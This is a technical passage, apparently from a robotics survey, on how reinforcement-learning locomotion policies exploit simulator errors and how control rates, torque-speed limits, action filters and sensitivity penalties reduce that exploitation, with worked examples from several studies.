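The strongest reason to keep a fast policy is that robots sometimes have to react quickly. In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that set the joint torques of a Unitree A1 directly at 200 Hz, with no PD controller. They compared it with a policy that set target positions at 50 Hz for a 200 Hz PD controller.

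They then kicked both standing robots downwards. The robot with the 50 Hz policy survived a gentle kick but fell after a harder one. The robot with the 200 Hz policy survived three kicks, even though the last one knocked its body to the floor. In simulation, the torque policy learned more slowly at first but reached a higher return than position policies with three stiffness gains.

Chen and colleagues expected the torque policy to be harder to transfer but found that it wasn't. It walked on grass, pebbles and an air mattress, with only occasional jerky commands, which the motors tolerated. This is a counterexample to the idea that 200 Hz policies exploit the simulator too much to be useful. Unlike the ANYmal C policy that vibrated, it trained with varied ground friction, random pushes and sensor noise, which may have made fast exploits unreliable.

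The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy rate, because the two policies also used different types of action and slightly different rewards. People delivered the kicks, so the strength of the kicks varied, and Chen and colleagues note that training with downward kicks could make the position policy more robust. A torque policy also depends more on a high rate than a position policy does, because it has to make every correction itself.

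Holt, Davchev and colleagues (2025) try to combine the advantages of fast and slow policies in *EvoControl*. They argue that fast policies are hard to train because the algorithm has to work out which of many actions earned a reward, and because random exploration is inefficient. A slow policy with a PD controller is easier to train, but the PD formula limits what the pair can do. So EvoControl uses PPO to train a slow policy and evolution strategies to train a fast network that replaces the PD controller. Evolution strategies score whole episodes, so they don't have to assign credit to single actions.

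EvoControl earned higher rewards than existing methods, especially on tasks that need fast, safety-critical reactions. But its fast network can send rapid commands that a slow policy can't, so it would need the same checks for exploitation as any other fast policy.

### Letting the policy choose its rate

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, let the policy decide how long to hold each action. Along with its joint targets, the policy outputs a number of steps, and it doesn't act again until they have passed. The reward for each decision is

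sum of the discounted rewards during the hold − c

where c is a fixed charge for acting. The charge gives the policy a reason to hold an action for longer when nothing urgent is happening.

On a four-legged Unitree Go1, the adaptive policy acted about 17 times a second while the robot stood still and up to 50 times a second after a push. On average, it acted less than half as often as a fixed 50 Hz policy. The two earned nearly the same reward in simulation, where policies typically scored around 30 points. On the real robot, the adaptive policy earned 2.58 points more than the fixed one. The simulated and real tests weren't identical, but this pattern is what one would expect if the 50 Hz policy relied more on details of the simulator.

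A fixed 20 Hz policy did nearly as well on average in simulation as the adaptive policy, but much less consistently. Across five training runs, its mean reward ranged from 21.5 to 31.7, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for the adaptive policy. An engineer who trains only one slow policy could easily get one with low reward.

The per-action penalty c protects less well against exploitation than a fixed slow control rate. It discourages jitter but doesn't prevent it, so an exploit that gains more than c in reward per action still increases the policy's total reward.

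### Exploits that survive a slow policy

Many exploits don't need fast commands.

| Exploit | Why slowing the policy doesn't stop it |
|---|---|
| Sliding on the hips or gliding feet | The robot only has to keep a posture. |
| Stamping to get a violent push from the floor | One command is enough for each stamp. |
| Resting a limb on exaggerated joint friction | The joint is supposed to stay still. |
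| Gripping an object by sinking into it | The hand only has to keep squeezing. |
| Vibration of an unstable simulated joint | The engine and PD controller produce it between actions. |

A slower policy can also still shake moderately fast. A 50 Hz policy can reverse a joint 50 times a second. If a flaw rewards shaking at 10 Hz, the policy rate would have to fall below 20 Hz to rule it out, and at that rate the robot may react too slowly to keep its balance.

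Very long holds can even make a policy more dependent on the simulator. If a simulated body moves 0.1 m/s faster than the real one, the real robot ends up 2 mm behind its simulated position after a 20 ms hold and 2 cm behind after a 200 ms hold. A policy that places the robot's feet precisely could learn to rely on the simulated positions.

To find out whether a slower control rate removes an exploit, the engineer has to train a new policy at that rate. A policy trained at 50 Hz would probably make the robot stumble at 25 Hz even if it exploited nothing, because each action would last twice as long as in training.

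## Joint, speed and torque limits below the hardware ratings

Even a slow policy can earn simulated reward with torque that the real motors can't produce. Engineers guard against this by limiting each joint's position, speed and torque in the simulator, often to less than the manufacturer's ratings. How a torque limit varies with speed can matter as much as its size. When one team replaced a simple limit with one that was tighter at high speed and closer to the real motor's behavior, its robot's top speed in simulation rose from 11.0 to 12.4 m/s.

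### Why the peak rating is too generous

A motor can usually reach its rated peak torque only at low speed, for a short time and with a well-charged battery.

A motor can produce less torque at high speed because, as it spins, it also acts as a generator. The voltage it generates, called back-EMF, opposes the battery and grows with speed, leaving less voltage to drive the current that torque depends on.

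A motor's heat output grows roughly with the square of its torque, so a motor working at three times the torque it can sustain produces about nine times the heat. A simulator that doesn't model temperature lets the policy hold peak torque indefinitely. In *SwingBot*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 10 kg humanoid to swing along overhead bars with hooks on its wrists. In five ordinary trials on the real robot, 26 of 28 swings succeeded, but only three trials reached all eight planned swings. Failures generally came after several swings, when the hot shoulder motors could still hold the robot on the bar but couldn't carry it to the next one. The arm joints had a 10 N·m torque limit, but a fixed limit can't represent a motor that weakens as it warms up.

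A better motor model can reduce heating without a tighter limit. *Contact-UAN* (2026) reports that in tests on a humanoid, a baseline policy triggered the motors' overheating protection within a few seconds. A policy trained with a learned correction to the motor model walked about as fast with less torque. In a jumping test, the policy trained without the correction failed on landing, which the researchers consider consistent with the policy having exploited errors in the motor model.

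Joint ranges need a margin too, because hitting an end stop can damage a robot. A simulated end stop never breaks, so a policy could use it as a brake. A joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² turning at 10 rad/s carries 5 J of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 1° takes an average torque of 286 N·m, which the gears may have to withstand. A motor that can brake with 60 N·m needs 4.8° to stop the same joint. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a margin that protects a slow joint may be too small for a fast one.

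### Box limits and torque-speed curves

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* that many training frameworks give each motor one maximum torque and one maximum speed. The policy may use any combination within these two limits, including full torque at full speed.

A real motor can't do that. In a simple model, a motor with voltage V, resistance R and motor constant k has

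current = (V − k × speed) / R

torque = k × current

At zero speed, the voltage would allow a torque of τ₀ = kV/R. The torque reaches zero at a speed of ω₀ = V/k. Between these points, it falls in a straight line. The electronics also cap the current, which sets a peak torque τ_peak, so the available torque at speed ω is

τ_max = the smaller of τ_peak and τ₀ × (1 − ω/ω₀)

The two limits meet at the corner of the curve, which engineers call its knee.

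Take an invented motor with τ_peak = 60 N·m, τ₀ = 120 N·m and ω₀ = 20 rad/s. Its corner is at 10 rad/s.

| Speed | Box limit | Real motor | Real motor, voltage down 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rad/s | 60 N·m | 60 N·m | 60 N·m |
| 10 rad/s | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| 15 rad/s | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| 19 rad/s | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 rad/s | 60 | 0 | 0 |

At 19 rad/s, the box permits ten times the torque that the real motor can produce. At full speed it permits 1,200 W of mechanical power, twice the motor's maximum of 600 W. A policy that learns to jump by straightening the knees at 19 rad/s would barely get the real robot off the ground. As the last column shows, a 10% drop in battery voltage removes 40% of the torque at 15 rad/s but none below 8 rad/s.

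Engineers might instead keep a fixed margin, such as 80 or 90% of each rating. This shrinks the box without changing its shape.

| Share of both ratings | Corner of the box | Real torque at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 N·m at 20 rad/s | 0 N·m |
| 90% | 54 N·m at 18 rad/s | 12 N·m |
| 80% | 48 N·m at 16 rad/s | 24 N·m |
| 67% | 40 N·m at 13.3 rad/s | 40 N·m |

For this motor, the box formed by the torque and speed limits fits inside the real torque-speed curve only when the engineer cuts both limits to two thirds of their ratings. That cut removes a third of the torque that the motor can produce at low speed, which a robot needs to stand up or carry a load.

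The linear fall applies only when the torque acts in the direction of motion. When a motor brakes, the back-EMF helps drive the current, so the available torque doesn't fall in the same way. But braking with 60 N·m at 15 rad/s absorbs 900 W of mechanical power, which heats the motor or flows back towards the battery.

In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to do flips and breakdancing. They argue that the joint-range and simple torque limits used in earlier humanoid training are insufficient for such fast motion. Hard braking can trip the robot's overcurrent protection or overheat its motors, so they discourage it by subtracting reward when a joint absorbs more than a set amount of power.

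### A box inside the motor curve

An engineer can keep a simple box-shaped limit by placing its corner on the motor's measured torque-speed curve. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how torque falls with speed in the Booster T1 humanoid's motors, then used the corner of each curve as the torque and speed limit in simulation.

| Joint | Torque limit | Speed limit | Power at the corner |
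|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 60 N·m | 12.57 rad/s | 754 W |
| Hip, forward and back | 45 N·m | 16.76 rad/s | 754 W |
| Hip, other directions, and waist | 25 N·m | 12.57 rad/s | 314 W |

The real motor can produce every combination of torque and speed inside such a box, at least at the voltage and temperature of the measurement. But the policy can't use the sloping part of the curve. The invented motor above could still produce 30 N·m at 15 rad/s, but a box with its corner at 10 rad/s excludes that point.

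The real T1 could still walk at up to 1 m/s and run at up to 2 m/s. It also stayed upright when hit by a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. Chen and colleagues estimate the impulse at up to about 50 N·s, which is all the momentum a ball gains in such a fall.

These results show that the limits left enough torque for running, but they don't show how much exploitation the limits prevented. The team also corrected the simulated rotor inertia, varied friction, mass and motor gains during training, and removed example motions that often reached the torque limits. An ablation in the paper compares sets of motion data, not limits.

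### A front flip with impossible torque

The clearest evidence that policies exploit box limits comes from Kang and colleagues' one-legged robot, which has a knee, an ankle and a flat foot. It weighs 12.45 kg and stands 89 cm tall with its leg straight. To do a front flip, it has to push off hard while its joints are moving fast, then fold its knee quickly in the air. Folding the leg brought the robot's mass inwards and raised its rotation speed from 7.4 to 10.6 rad/s.

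The team trained one policy with a box limit and another with a torque-speed curve, clipping any torque outside the curve.

| Training limit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Box | simulation with the box | full flip |
| Box | simulation with the curve | landed before completing the flip |
| Curve | simulation with the curve | full flip |
| Curve | real robot | full flip |

The policy trained with box limits commanded more torque than the motors could produce at take-off and again while the robot folded its knee. With the torque-speed curve in place, the simulated motors delivered less torque, and the robot rotated too slowly to complete the flip. The flip had depended on torque that the real motor doesn't have, so the policy was exploiting the simulator.

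Some of the failure may be ordinary specialisation to the box, but the recorded torques went outside the curve at the moments that mattered for the flip. The curve-trained policy could flip within the motor's limits, so using the curve didn't prevent the robot from doing it. The team didn't run the box-trained policy on the robot and reported rotation rather than return, so the size of the exploitation gap is unknown.

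When the robot lands, the ground pushes back through the leg with a load that can exceed anything the motor produces, so even a perfect torque-speed curve wouldn't have protected it. In one set of tests, a gear in the ankle broke on the second flip. Kang and colleagues then penalised the estimated load on the joints during training, and the new policy completed eight flips without damage. It landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which cut the estimated peak torque on the gear from about 21 to 17 N·m. The lower peak is encouraging, but gears also wear out, so comparing two flips with eight is weak evidence about durability.

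### A tighter boundary and a faster robot

The straight line in the simple motor model is still too generous at high speed. Robot motors use alternating current, and the voltage they need has two components at right angles. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, include both:

v_q = R·i + N·ω·ψ

v_d = N·ω·L·i (ignoring its sign)

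v_q² + v_d² ≤ (0.95 × V/√3)²

Here i is the current, ω the motor's speed before the gearbox, N its number of magnetic pole pairs, ψ the strength of its magnets and L its inductance. The simple model leaves out v_d. If v_q is 80% of the permitted voltage, the simple model shows 20% to spare, but if v_d is 60%, nothing is left, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Since v_d grows with both speed and current, the two models differ most when both are high. Tao and colleagues also reduce the simulated torque at high current to account for magnetic saturation, in which extra current produces less and less extra torque.

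The factor of 0.95 is a fixed margin on voltage rather than torque. On the simple invented motor, it would leave torque unchanged below 9 rad/s and reduce it by 20% at 15 rad/s. The margin therefore reduces torque most at the speeds where a low battery would have the most effect.

The team trained policies for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot, with three torque boundaries and tested them in MuJoCo under realistic limits. Body wobble is the sum of the squared pitch and roll speeds, expressed relative to the best method.

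| Boundary in training | Top simulated speed | Body wobble |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 11.0 m/s | 1.21 |
| Straight-line fall | 11.7 m/s | 1.07 |
| Refined curve | 12.4 m/s | 1.00 |

The robot was fastest when its policy was trained with the torque boundary that was tightest at high speed. Tao and colleagues explain that policies trained with a box-shaped boundary rely on torque that the motors can't supply. When the motors' limits cut that torque, the robot loses power and its body pitches back and forth.

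The training commands mattered just as much. The team kept each new speed command within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, so the commands didn't require impossible accelerations. Using random commands instead also lowered the top speed from 12.4 to 11.0 m/s, even with the refined curve.

With the refined curve, the real robot reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, above the simulated top speed, and 11.65 m/s outdoors, below it. The boundaries were compared only in simulation, with one speed per method, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training. But the result agrees with the Spot experiment, where calibrating the motor limits, in that case mostly by raising them, also made the robot faster.

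Engineers can add a torque limit to a learned motor model. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) simulated the ANYmal robot's motors with a neural network trained to imitate them. At maximum speed, the network still allowed torques that a real motor can't produce, so the team added a limit that falls linearly as speed increases. The real robot then jumped a 0.6 m gap and climbed a 0.55 m box. Its torques were higher than in simulation, which the team attributes to having set the simulated limits too low.

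### How engineers enforce limits

An engineer can enforce these limits by clipping the policy's commands, clipping the motor torque, penalising violations or ending the episode after one. Each method leaves the policy something to exploit or makes learning harder.

Clipping the command keeps the target position within the joint's range. With a PD controller, it also limits torque near the end stop. If a joint is 0.1 rad from its limit and the stiffness gain is 80 N·m/rad, the controller can pull it towards the limit with at most 8 N·m. Without clipping, the policy could set a target 0.5 rad away and produce 40 N·m. Even with clipping, a joint that is already moving fast can still hit the stop.

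Xiong and colleagues clipped the swinging robot's commands to the measured joint limits, both in training and on the real robot. The simulated robot completed the task with or without clipping, but without it the simulator could produce quite different torques for nearly the same joint positions. The team calls clipping necessary for transfer but reports no trial of an unclipped policy on the real robot, so it is unclear how much clipping helped there.

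Clipping also gives every target beyond the limit the same effect, so with a 1 rad limit, targets of 1.1 and 3 rad earn the same reward. The policy's outputs can therefore drift far beyond the limit, and PPO's small random changes may then never bring the target back into range. A small penalty on the amount clipped would help.

Clipping the torque directly prevents the policy from exceeding the simulated boundary, but the policy may still run along that boundary much of the time, as Kang and colleagues' robot did during take-off. Any error in the boundary then directly affects the motion. If the reward penalises torque only after clipping, the policy receives no extra penalty for commanding torque far beyond the boundary.

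High stiffness gains make torque saturation worse. With a 25 N·m limit and a gain of 50, the controller reaches full torque when the joint is 29° from its target. With a gain of 400, it does so at only 3.6°, which is closer to on-off control. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one trained policy on a simulated G1 arm at different gains. Raising the gain from 30 to 400 increased both energy use and time at the torque limit about eightfold. The real arm used a gain of 50 and kept the torque limit, without losing the success rate of higher gains.

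If a torque limit below the motor's maximum applies only in simulation, the real joints respond more strongly than the simulated ones, as ANYmal's may have done. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged Unitree B1 whose torques are scaled and clipped the same way in simulation and on the real robot. A simulated torque curve that matches the motor doesn't require this step on the robot, because the real motor already imposes the curve.

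Penalties give the policy information before it reaches a limit, but it can still learn to violate the limit when doing so earns more reward than the penalty removes. Booster Lab subtracts the same amount however far a joint goes past its limit, so making a large violation slightly smaller earns the policy nothing. Tao and colleagues penalise the squared excess with a weight of 10, so going 0.1 rad past the limit subtracts only 0.1 from the reward, while following the speed command perfectly earns 1.

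Kang and colleagues use a *relaxed log barrier*, which changes slowly at safe values and steeply beyond the limit. For a quantity x with limits of ±30 and a transition width of 1, it is

b(x) = f(x + 30) + f(30 − x)

where f(z) = ln z if z is at least 1, and f(z) = −½((z − 2)² − 1) otherwise. For the joint load on their robot, this gives 5.6 at 25 N·m, 2.6 at 30 N·m and −19.8 at 35 N·m, before weighting. An ordinary logarithm would fall to minus infinity at the limit and make training unstable.

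Even this penalty wasn't enough. An impact is so brief that the reward from the rest of the flip may outweigh the one large penalty it incurs. Averaging the load over each policy step also hides short peaks. With a 20 ms step, 600 N·m for 1 ms counts the same as 30 N·m for the whole step, although the first is far more likely to break a gear.

Kang and colleagues also ended the episode with 50% probability each time the load passed a critical threshold. Losing all future reward imitates breaking the robot better than a fixed penalty does. Ending the episode at every overload would have stopped most early attempts at the first bad landing, leaving the policy little chance to learn what comes next. With the 50% rule, an average of one in eight attempts continues after three overloads.

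Ending an episode when the robot breaks a limit can encourage the policy to break limits if the expected future rewards are mostly negative, because termination avoids those rewards. Booster Lab's reward subtracts 200 when an episode terminates, which greatly reduces this incentive.

### Scaling torque limits and easing them in

Tight limits can also prevent a robot from learning. Abdolhosseini (2019), in *Learning locomotion*, trained simulated characters with torque limits between 0.6 and 1.6 times the default. According to a summary by Reda and colleagues, higher limits led to higher reward, while lower limits made training more likely to get stuck on a poor solution. Below some threshold, the characters didn't walk at all.

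Any motion possible at 0.6 times the default torque limit is also possible at 1.6 times, so loosening the limit can't lower the best achievable reward. The higher reward is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't mean that a real robot would do better, since its motors may not be able to produce the extra torque.

It is more useful for an engineer to know the lowest torque limit that still lets the robot walk. Suppose a 40 kg robot stands on one bent leg, with its weight acting 10 cm from the knee. The knee needs about 39 N·m to support it. With a limit of 35 N·m, the robot can still stand with straight legs and collect reward for not falling, but it can't take a step with a bent knee. Reda and colleagues found that policies which set target positions are especially prone to learning to stand still, because one constant set of targets keeps the robot upright.

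Xiong and colleagues found a similar threshold for the hips of their swinging robot, which uses its legs to build momentum. The simulated robot failed with a limit of 1 N·m. Success rose sharply once the hips had a small usable amount of torque, and only gradually after that. The motion used much less than the hardware limit of 16 N·m, so an engineer could probably set the limit well below that without losing the skill. A sweep like this is a better guide than a fixed percentage because it shows how much torque the task needs.

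Reda and colleagues suggest a curriculum that starts training with high torque limits and lowers them gradually, though they report no experiment of their own on it. High limits make it easier to discover walking, and lowering them later pushes the policy towards gentler, more natural motion. For example, an engineer could start at 1.6 times the intended limit and lower the multiplier by 0.1 each time the return recovers.

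A curriculum that gradually reduces the available torque carries the same risk as coarse training with a fine finish, because the policy may not unlearn its early gait. If that gait depends on torque that is later removed, as the box-trained flip did, each small reduction may make the gait worse without leading the policy to a different one.

Wang and colleagues use a related approach for the G1. They first train a policy to imitate many fast motions, then freeze it and train a small second network to correct its actions under realistic motor constraints. Tao and colleagues instead keep the motor limits fixed and make the task harder, raising the maximum commanded forward speed from 1 to 6 and then 12 m/s. Their policy never trains with torque the motors can't produce, but the method works only if the robot can already do the easiest version of the task within its limits.

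## Action filters and limits on how fast commands change

A torque limit caps how hard a motor can push, but the policy can still switch from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other with every action. An action filter smooths the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Experiments on real machines show that filters can make motion much less jerky. Their main drawback is that they delay the commands. None of the studies below measures an exploitation gap, so it is unclear how much filters reduce exploitation.

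### The first-order low-pass filter

The simplest filter blends each new action with the filter's previous output:

y_t = b·y_(t−1) + (1 − b)·a_t

Here a_t is the policy's action, y_t is the command that reaches the PD controller, and b is a number between 0 and 1. A larger b gives a smoother command. The filter is called "low-pass" because it leaves slow changes almost unchanged and shrinks fast ones.

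With b = 0.8 and a policy rate of 50 Hz, if the policy's target for a joint jumps from 0 to 10°, the command is 2° after the first action, 3.6° after the second and 6.7° after the fifth. If the target moves at a steady speed, the command trails it by b/(1 − b) = 4 actions, or 80 ms. The table shows the effect on a target that swings back and forth.

| Frequency of the swing | Share of the swing that passes | Delay |
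|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 87% | 72 ms |
| 5 Hz | 34% | 30 ms |
| 10 Hz | 19% | 13 ms |
| 25 Hz | 11% | none |

Engineers usually describe a filter by its cutoff, the frequency at which it passes 71% of a signal's amplitude. The cutoff here is about 1.8 Hz. Earlier work on legged robots used higher cutoffs, with 5 Hz on the four-legged Jueying and 4 Hz in an ablation on a jumping biped. First-order filters with those cutoffs would delay slow signals by about 32 ms and 40 ms, respectively.

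The cutoff depends on the policy rate as well as on b. At 200 Hz, b = 0.8 gives a cutoff of about 7 Hz and a delay of 20 ms. Changing the policy rate without adjusting b therefore changes the filter too. If b is 0.8 at 50 Hz, keeping roughly the same filter at 100 Hz requires b = √0.8, or about 0.89.

A filter makes fast swings smaller but, unlike a lower policy rate, doesn't make them less frequent. If a contact flaw moves the robot forward a little each time a foot reverses direction, however small the swing, the policy can still exploit the flaw by shaking the foot at 25 Hz. If the forward movement grows with the size of the swing, the filter removes most of it.

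### Moving averages, Butterworth filters and caps

A moving average outputs the mean of the last N actions. It delays slow signals by (N − 1)/2 steps, so averaging five actions adds a delay of two steps. An action drops out of the average after N steps, whereas in a first-order filter its influence only fades.

A Butterworth filter separates slow and fast commands more sharply. Its order, n, sets how sharply:

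share that passes = 1/√(1 + (frequency/cutoff)^(2n))

At twice the cutoff frequency, a first-order filter reduces an oscillation to 45% of its amplitude, and a fourth-order filter reduces it to 6%. The fourth-order filter also delays slow signals about 2.6 times as long. With a 2.5 Hz cutoff, the delay is about 165 ms, compared with about 64 ms for the first-order filter.

Engineers can instead cap how far the command may move per action:

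y_t = y_(t−1) + (a_t − y_(t−1), clipped to between −d and d)

With a cap of d = 3° per action at 50 Hz, a 2° correction passes at once, but a 30° move takes ten actions, or 200 ms. A first-order filter slows both by the same proportion, so the cap is better suited to a robot that needs quick small corrections. The cap also lets small vibrations through, since the policy can move the command 1.5° either side of a target 25 times a second without exceeding it. With a stiffness gain of 80 N·m/rad, this makes the torque swing by about 2 N·m in each direction.

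### What the policy has to observe, and how it can defeat a filter

With a filter, the effect of an action depends on the filter's previous output, y_(t−1). Suppose a joint is at 0° and the policy commands 0°. If the previous output was 10°, the filter now outputs 8°, and if it was −10°, the filter outputs −8°. With the same stiffness gain, the controller applies 11 N·m of torque in both cases, but in opposite directions. A policy that doesn't observe y_(t−1) can't distinguish these cases from its joint readings alone.

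The engineer can fix this by giving the policy either the filter's last output or a history of past actions as an input. With b = 0.8, the last 10 actions determine 89% of the filter's output and the last 20 determine 99%. The same fix applies to a cap on how fast commands change, because the previous command determines which commands are possible next. The policy in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* receives its last command along with the joint positions and speeds.

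Observing the filter's output also makes the filter easier to defeat. Rearranging the formula for b = 0.8 gives

a_t = 5·y_t − 4·y_(t−1)

A policy can make the filtered command jump from 0 to 10° by outputting 50° once and then 10°. It can make the command alternate between 10° and −10° at 25 Hz by alternating its output between 90° and −90°. If shaking earns enough reward, training is likely to produce these larger outputs.

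Clipping the policy's output before it enters the filter prevents the policy from using large outputs to produce fast changes despite the filter. With outputs limited to ±30°, the command can swing by only ±3.3° at 25 Hz. Clipping after the filter is much less effective, because large outputs can still move the command quickly within the allowed range. A cap on the change per action also prevents this, since larger outputs can't move the command faster than the cap allows.

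### Filtering during training or only on the robot

A filter that is on during training fully counts as a conservative setting. The policy learns with the filter's delay and can start its movements earlier to compensate. Fast shaking also earns less reward in the simulator, so the policy is less likely to learn it.

A filter added only on the robot protects the motors but can't change what the policy learned. The early Open Ant policies moved by shaking their feet, so smoothing their commands on the robot would probably have made it shake more gently without going anywhere.

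The delay is also new to the policy. Suppose a policy steers a vehicle back to its path at 10 cm/s for every centimetre of error. This loop stays stable if its total delay is below π/20 seconds, or 157 ms. With a hardware delay of 140 ms, the vehicle slowly settles on the path. Adding the filter with b = 0.8 makes it swing from side to side, farther each time. A policy trained with the filter would have learned to correct more gently.

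Filtering during training also affects exploration. A filter with b = 0.8 cuts the size of PPO's random noise to a third. The remaining noise changes more slowly, which may help the robot discover its first step by chance, as a slower policy rate can. Some of the difference between training with and without a filter therefore probably comes from exploration.

### A filtered cart that still failed in the lab

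Xu and Tran filtered commands both in training and on the real machine, a motor-driven cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. Their first swing-up policy, which had no filter, worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor from −6.5 to 9.1 volts within 20 ms. The cart slipped, a plastic wheel broke, and they stopped the experiment after about two seconds.

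The reward explains why the policy used so much voltage. It subtracted 10 points per step when the pole hung straight down, but only 1 point for running the motor at its 10-volt limit. In simulation, the cart could not slip or break a wheel, so violent reversals had almost no drawback. This fits the definition of simulator exploitation fairly well, although the swing-up seemed to be working until the wheel broke.

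Xu and Tran warn about small timesteps because they think maximising total reward in a system that advances in steps tends to produce bang-bang commands. They used a 10 ms step throughout, so they didn't test whether smaller steps make this worse. A small timestep alone doesn't make a policy destructive, since their separate balancing policy used the same step with no filter and worked on the real cart, recovering from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14°.

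For the next swing-up policies, they used a first-order filter with a time constant of 0.3 seconds. At 100 actions per second, this gives b = 0.967, a cutoff of about 0.5 Hz and a delay of about 0.3 seconds. They chose such a strong filter to protect the equipment and say that tuning it could improve performance.

The filter didn't make the policies transfer. Those trained without domain randomisation brought the pole near upright in all 100 noise-free simulated episodes, after about 2.1 seconds on average, but never got it near upright on the real cart. Only one swing-up policy succeeded in the lab, and its training had varied three motor parameters by up to 5%. That policy typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pole upright and balanced.

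The filter kept the cart from destroying itself, but a large gap remained between simulation and reality, and the filter may have contributed to it. The filter has a time constant of 0.3 seconds, so each action affects the cart long after the policy takes it, but the five inputs that the paper lists for the swing-up policy don't include the filter's output. The paper doesn't compare returns with and without the filter, so it gives no estimate of how much exploitation the filter removed.

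### Filters on a loader and a rover

Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, trained policies that balance a 5-tonne skid-steer loader on its two front wheels. On the machine, they added the filter from the worked example (b = 0.8 at 50 Hz) to a policy that drives while balancing. The policy also worked without the filter. They say filtering improved its behaviour but give no figure.

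The added delay is easier to tolerate on the loader because its hydraulics already take 0.24 seconds to respond and the simulator included that lag. The filter therefore lengthened the delay the policy had trained with by only a third. Training had also penalised large and abrupt commands, so the filter had less to remove.

Large machines also topple more slowly than small ones. In 80 ms, a body's lean grows by about 28% if its weight sits 1 m above the point it balances on, and by about 65% if its weight sits 25 cm above it. Lorentz and colleagues also balanced a 100 kg vehicle and found it harder to control than the loader because its lower inertia requires faster, more precise commands. A filter that suits a loader could therefore make a small robot fall.

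In *Sim2Dust*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) compared three filters on a four-wheeled rover driving over basalt gravel in a laboratory that imitates the Moon's surface. The policy set the rover's forward and turning speeds 25 times a second to follow a moving target. They measured the rover's average distance from the target and its jerk, or how quickly its acceleration changed. One filter, Savitzky-Golay, fits a smooth curve to the last nine commands and reads a value off the curve. The delays in the table are calculated from the filters' settings, assuming this value comes from the middle of the curve.

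| Filter | Delay | Error at 5 cm/s | Error at 15 cm/s | Error at 25 cm/s | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 2.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.6 cm | 100% |
| Moving average, 5 actions | 80 ms | 2.2 cm | 3.7 cm | 4.2 cm | 33% |
| Butterworth, fourth-order, 2.5 Hz | 165 ms | 2.8 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.9 cm | 39% |
| Savitzky-Golay, 9 actions | 160 ms | 2.6 cm | 5.0 cm | 64.9 cm | 30% |

The moving average cut jerk by 67% and added only 0.6 cm of error at the highest speed. The Savitzky-Golay filter made the motion slightly smoother still, but the rover lost its target at 25 cm/s. Orsula and colleagues attribute this to the filter's delay. If the delays above are right, that can't be the whole explanation, because the Butterworth filter has about the same delay and didn't fail.

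Training probably helped the policy cope with the moving average. The simulator delayed actions by a random amount of up to 120 ms, so the policy had some experience with delays like the extra 80 ms from this filter. The other two filters add delays longer than 120 ms. The paper describes the filters as additions to the existing policy but doesn't say whether the team retrained it with each filter.

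These results are strong evidence that a simple filter can reduce jerk on this rover, but they provide little evidence about exploitation. At the two higher speeds, the unfiltered policy followed the target most closely on the real rover, so its fast commands don't appear to have depended on a simulator error, though they may have been bad for the machine.

Before deployment, an engineer can check whether a policy trained without a filter relies on fast command changes by running it in its training simulator twice, once with the filter added and once with a plain delay equal to the filter's lag. The delay leaves the fast changes intact, so if the return falls much further with the filter, the policy probably needs them. Repeating both runs in the reference simulation would help show whether those changes earn extra reward by exploiting the training simulator or by making useful quick corrections.

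### The objection from quick reactions

Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, object that filters considerably weaken a controller's response to pushes and can spoil fast motion. Arithmetic supports their objection. After a push, a filter with b = 0.8 passes only 20% of the policy's first correction and takes five actions to pass two thirds of it. Those five actions last 100 ms, during which a body in free fall drops 5 cm.

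Some useful motions also need abrupt commands. To swing the loader up onto its front wheels, Lorentz and colleagues' policy drove it backwards at full speed, then forwards, then backwards again. This bang-bang control worked on the real machine in 34 of 37 attempts. A strong filter would have softened each reversal and might have left the loader with too little momentum to tip up. Bang-bang commands are therefore not a reliable sign of exploitation, especially when the reversals are slow enough for the machine to follow.

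However, Xie and colleagues don't use a filter in their experiments, so they don't show how much one would reduce the robot's ability to recover. A policy trained with a filter can compensate for some of the delay, and a cap on the change per action doesn't delay small corrections. The objection applies most strongly to a slow filter that the engineer adds after training.

### Penalising sensitivity instead of speed

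Xie and colleagues think policies jitter because they overreact to small changes in their inputs. For example, if a change of 0.01 rad in a measured joint angle moves the policy's target by 0.5 rad, ordinary sensor noise will make the joint shake. PPO can also encourage jitter directly, because the random noise it adds to actions sometimes earns high reward in simulation, and the policy then learns to reproduce the noise.

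Their remedy is the action Jacobian penalty. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each action changes when each input describing the robot's state changes slightly. The method adds the sum of the squared entries to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = PPO loss + 10 × ‖J‖²

The penalty makes the policy less sensitive without adding delay, so a large push can still produce a large correction. For an ordinary network, computing the penalty makes each training update take about 1.5 times as long, and training also needed almost twice as many updates.

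Xie and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation by changing the policy. Their network receives only the pose that the robot should imitate at that moment, and outputs a matrix K and a vector k. The action is then

action = K × state + k + reference joint angles

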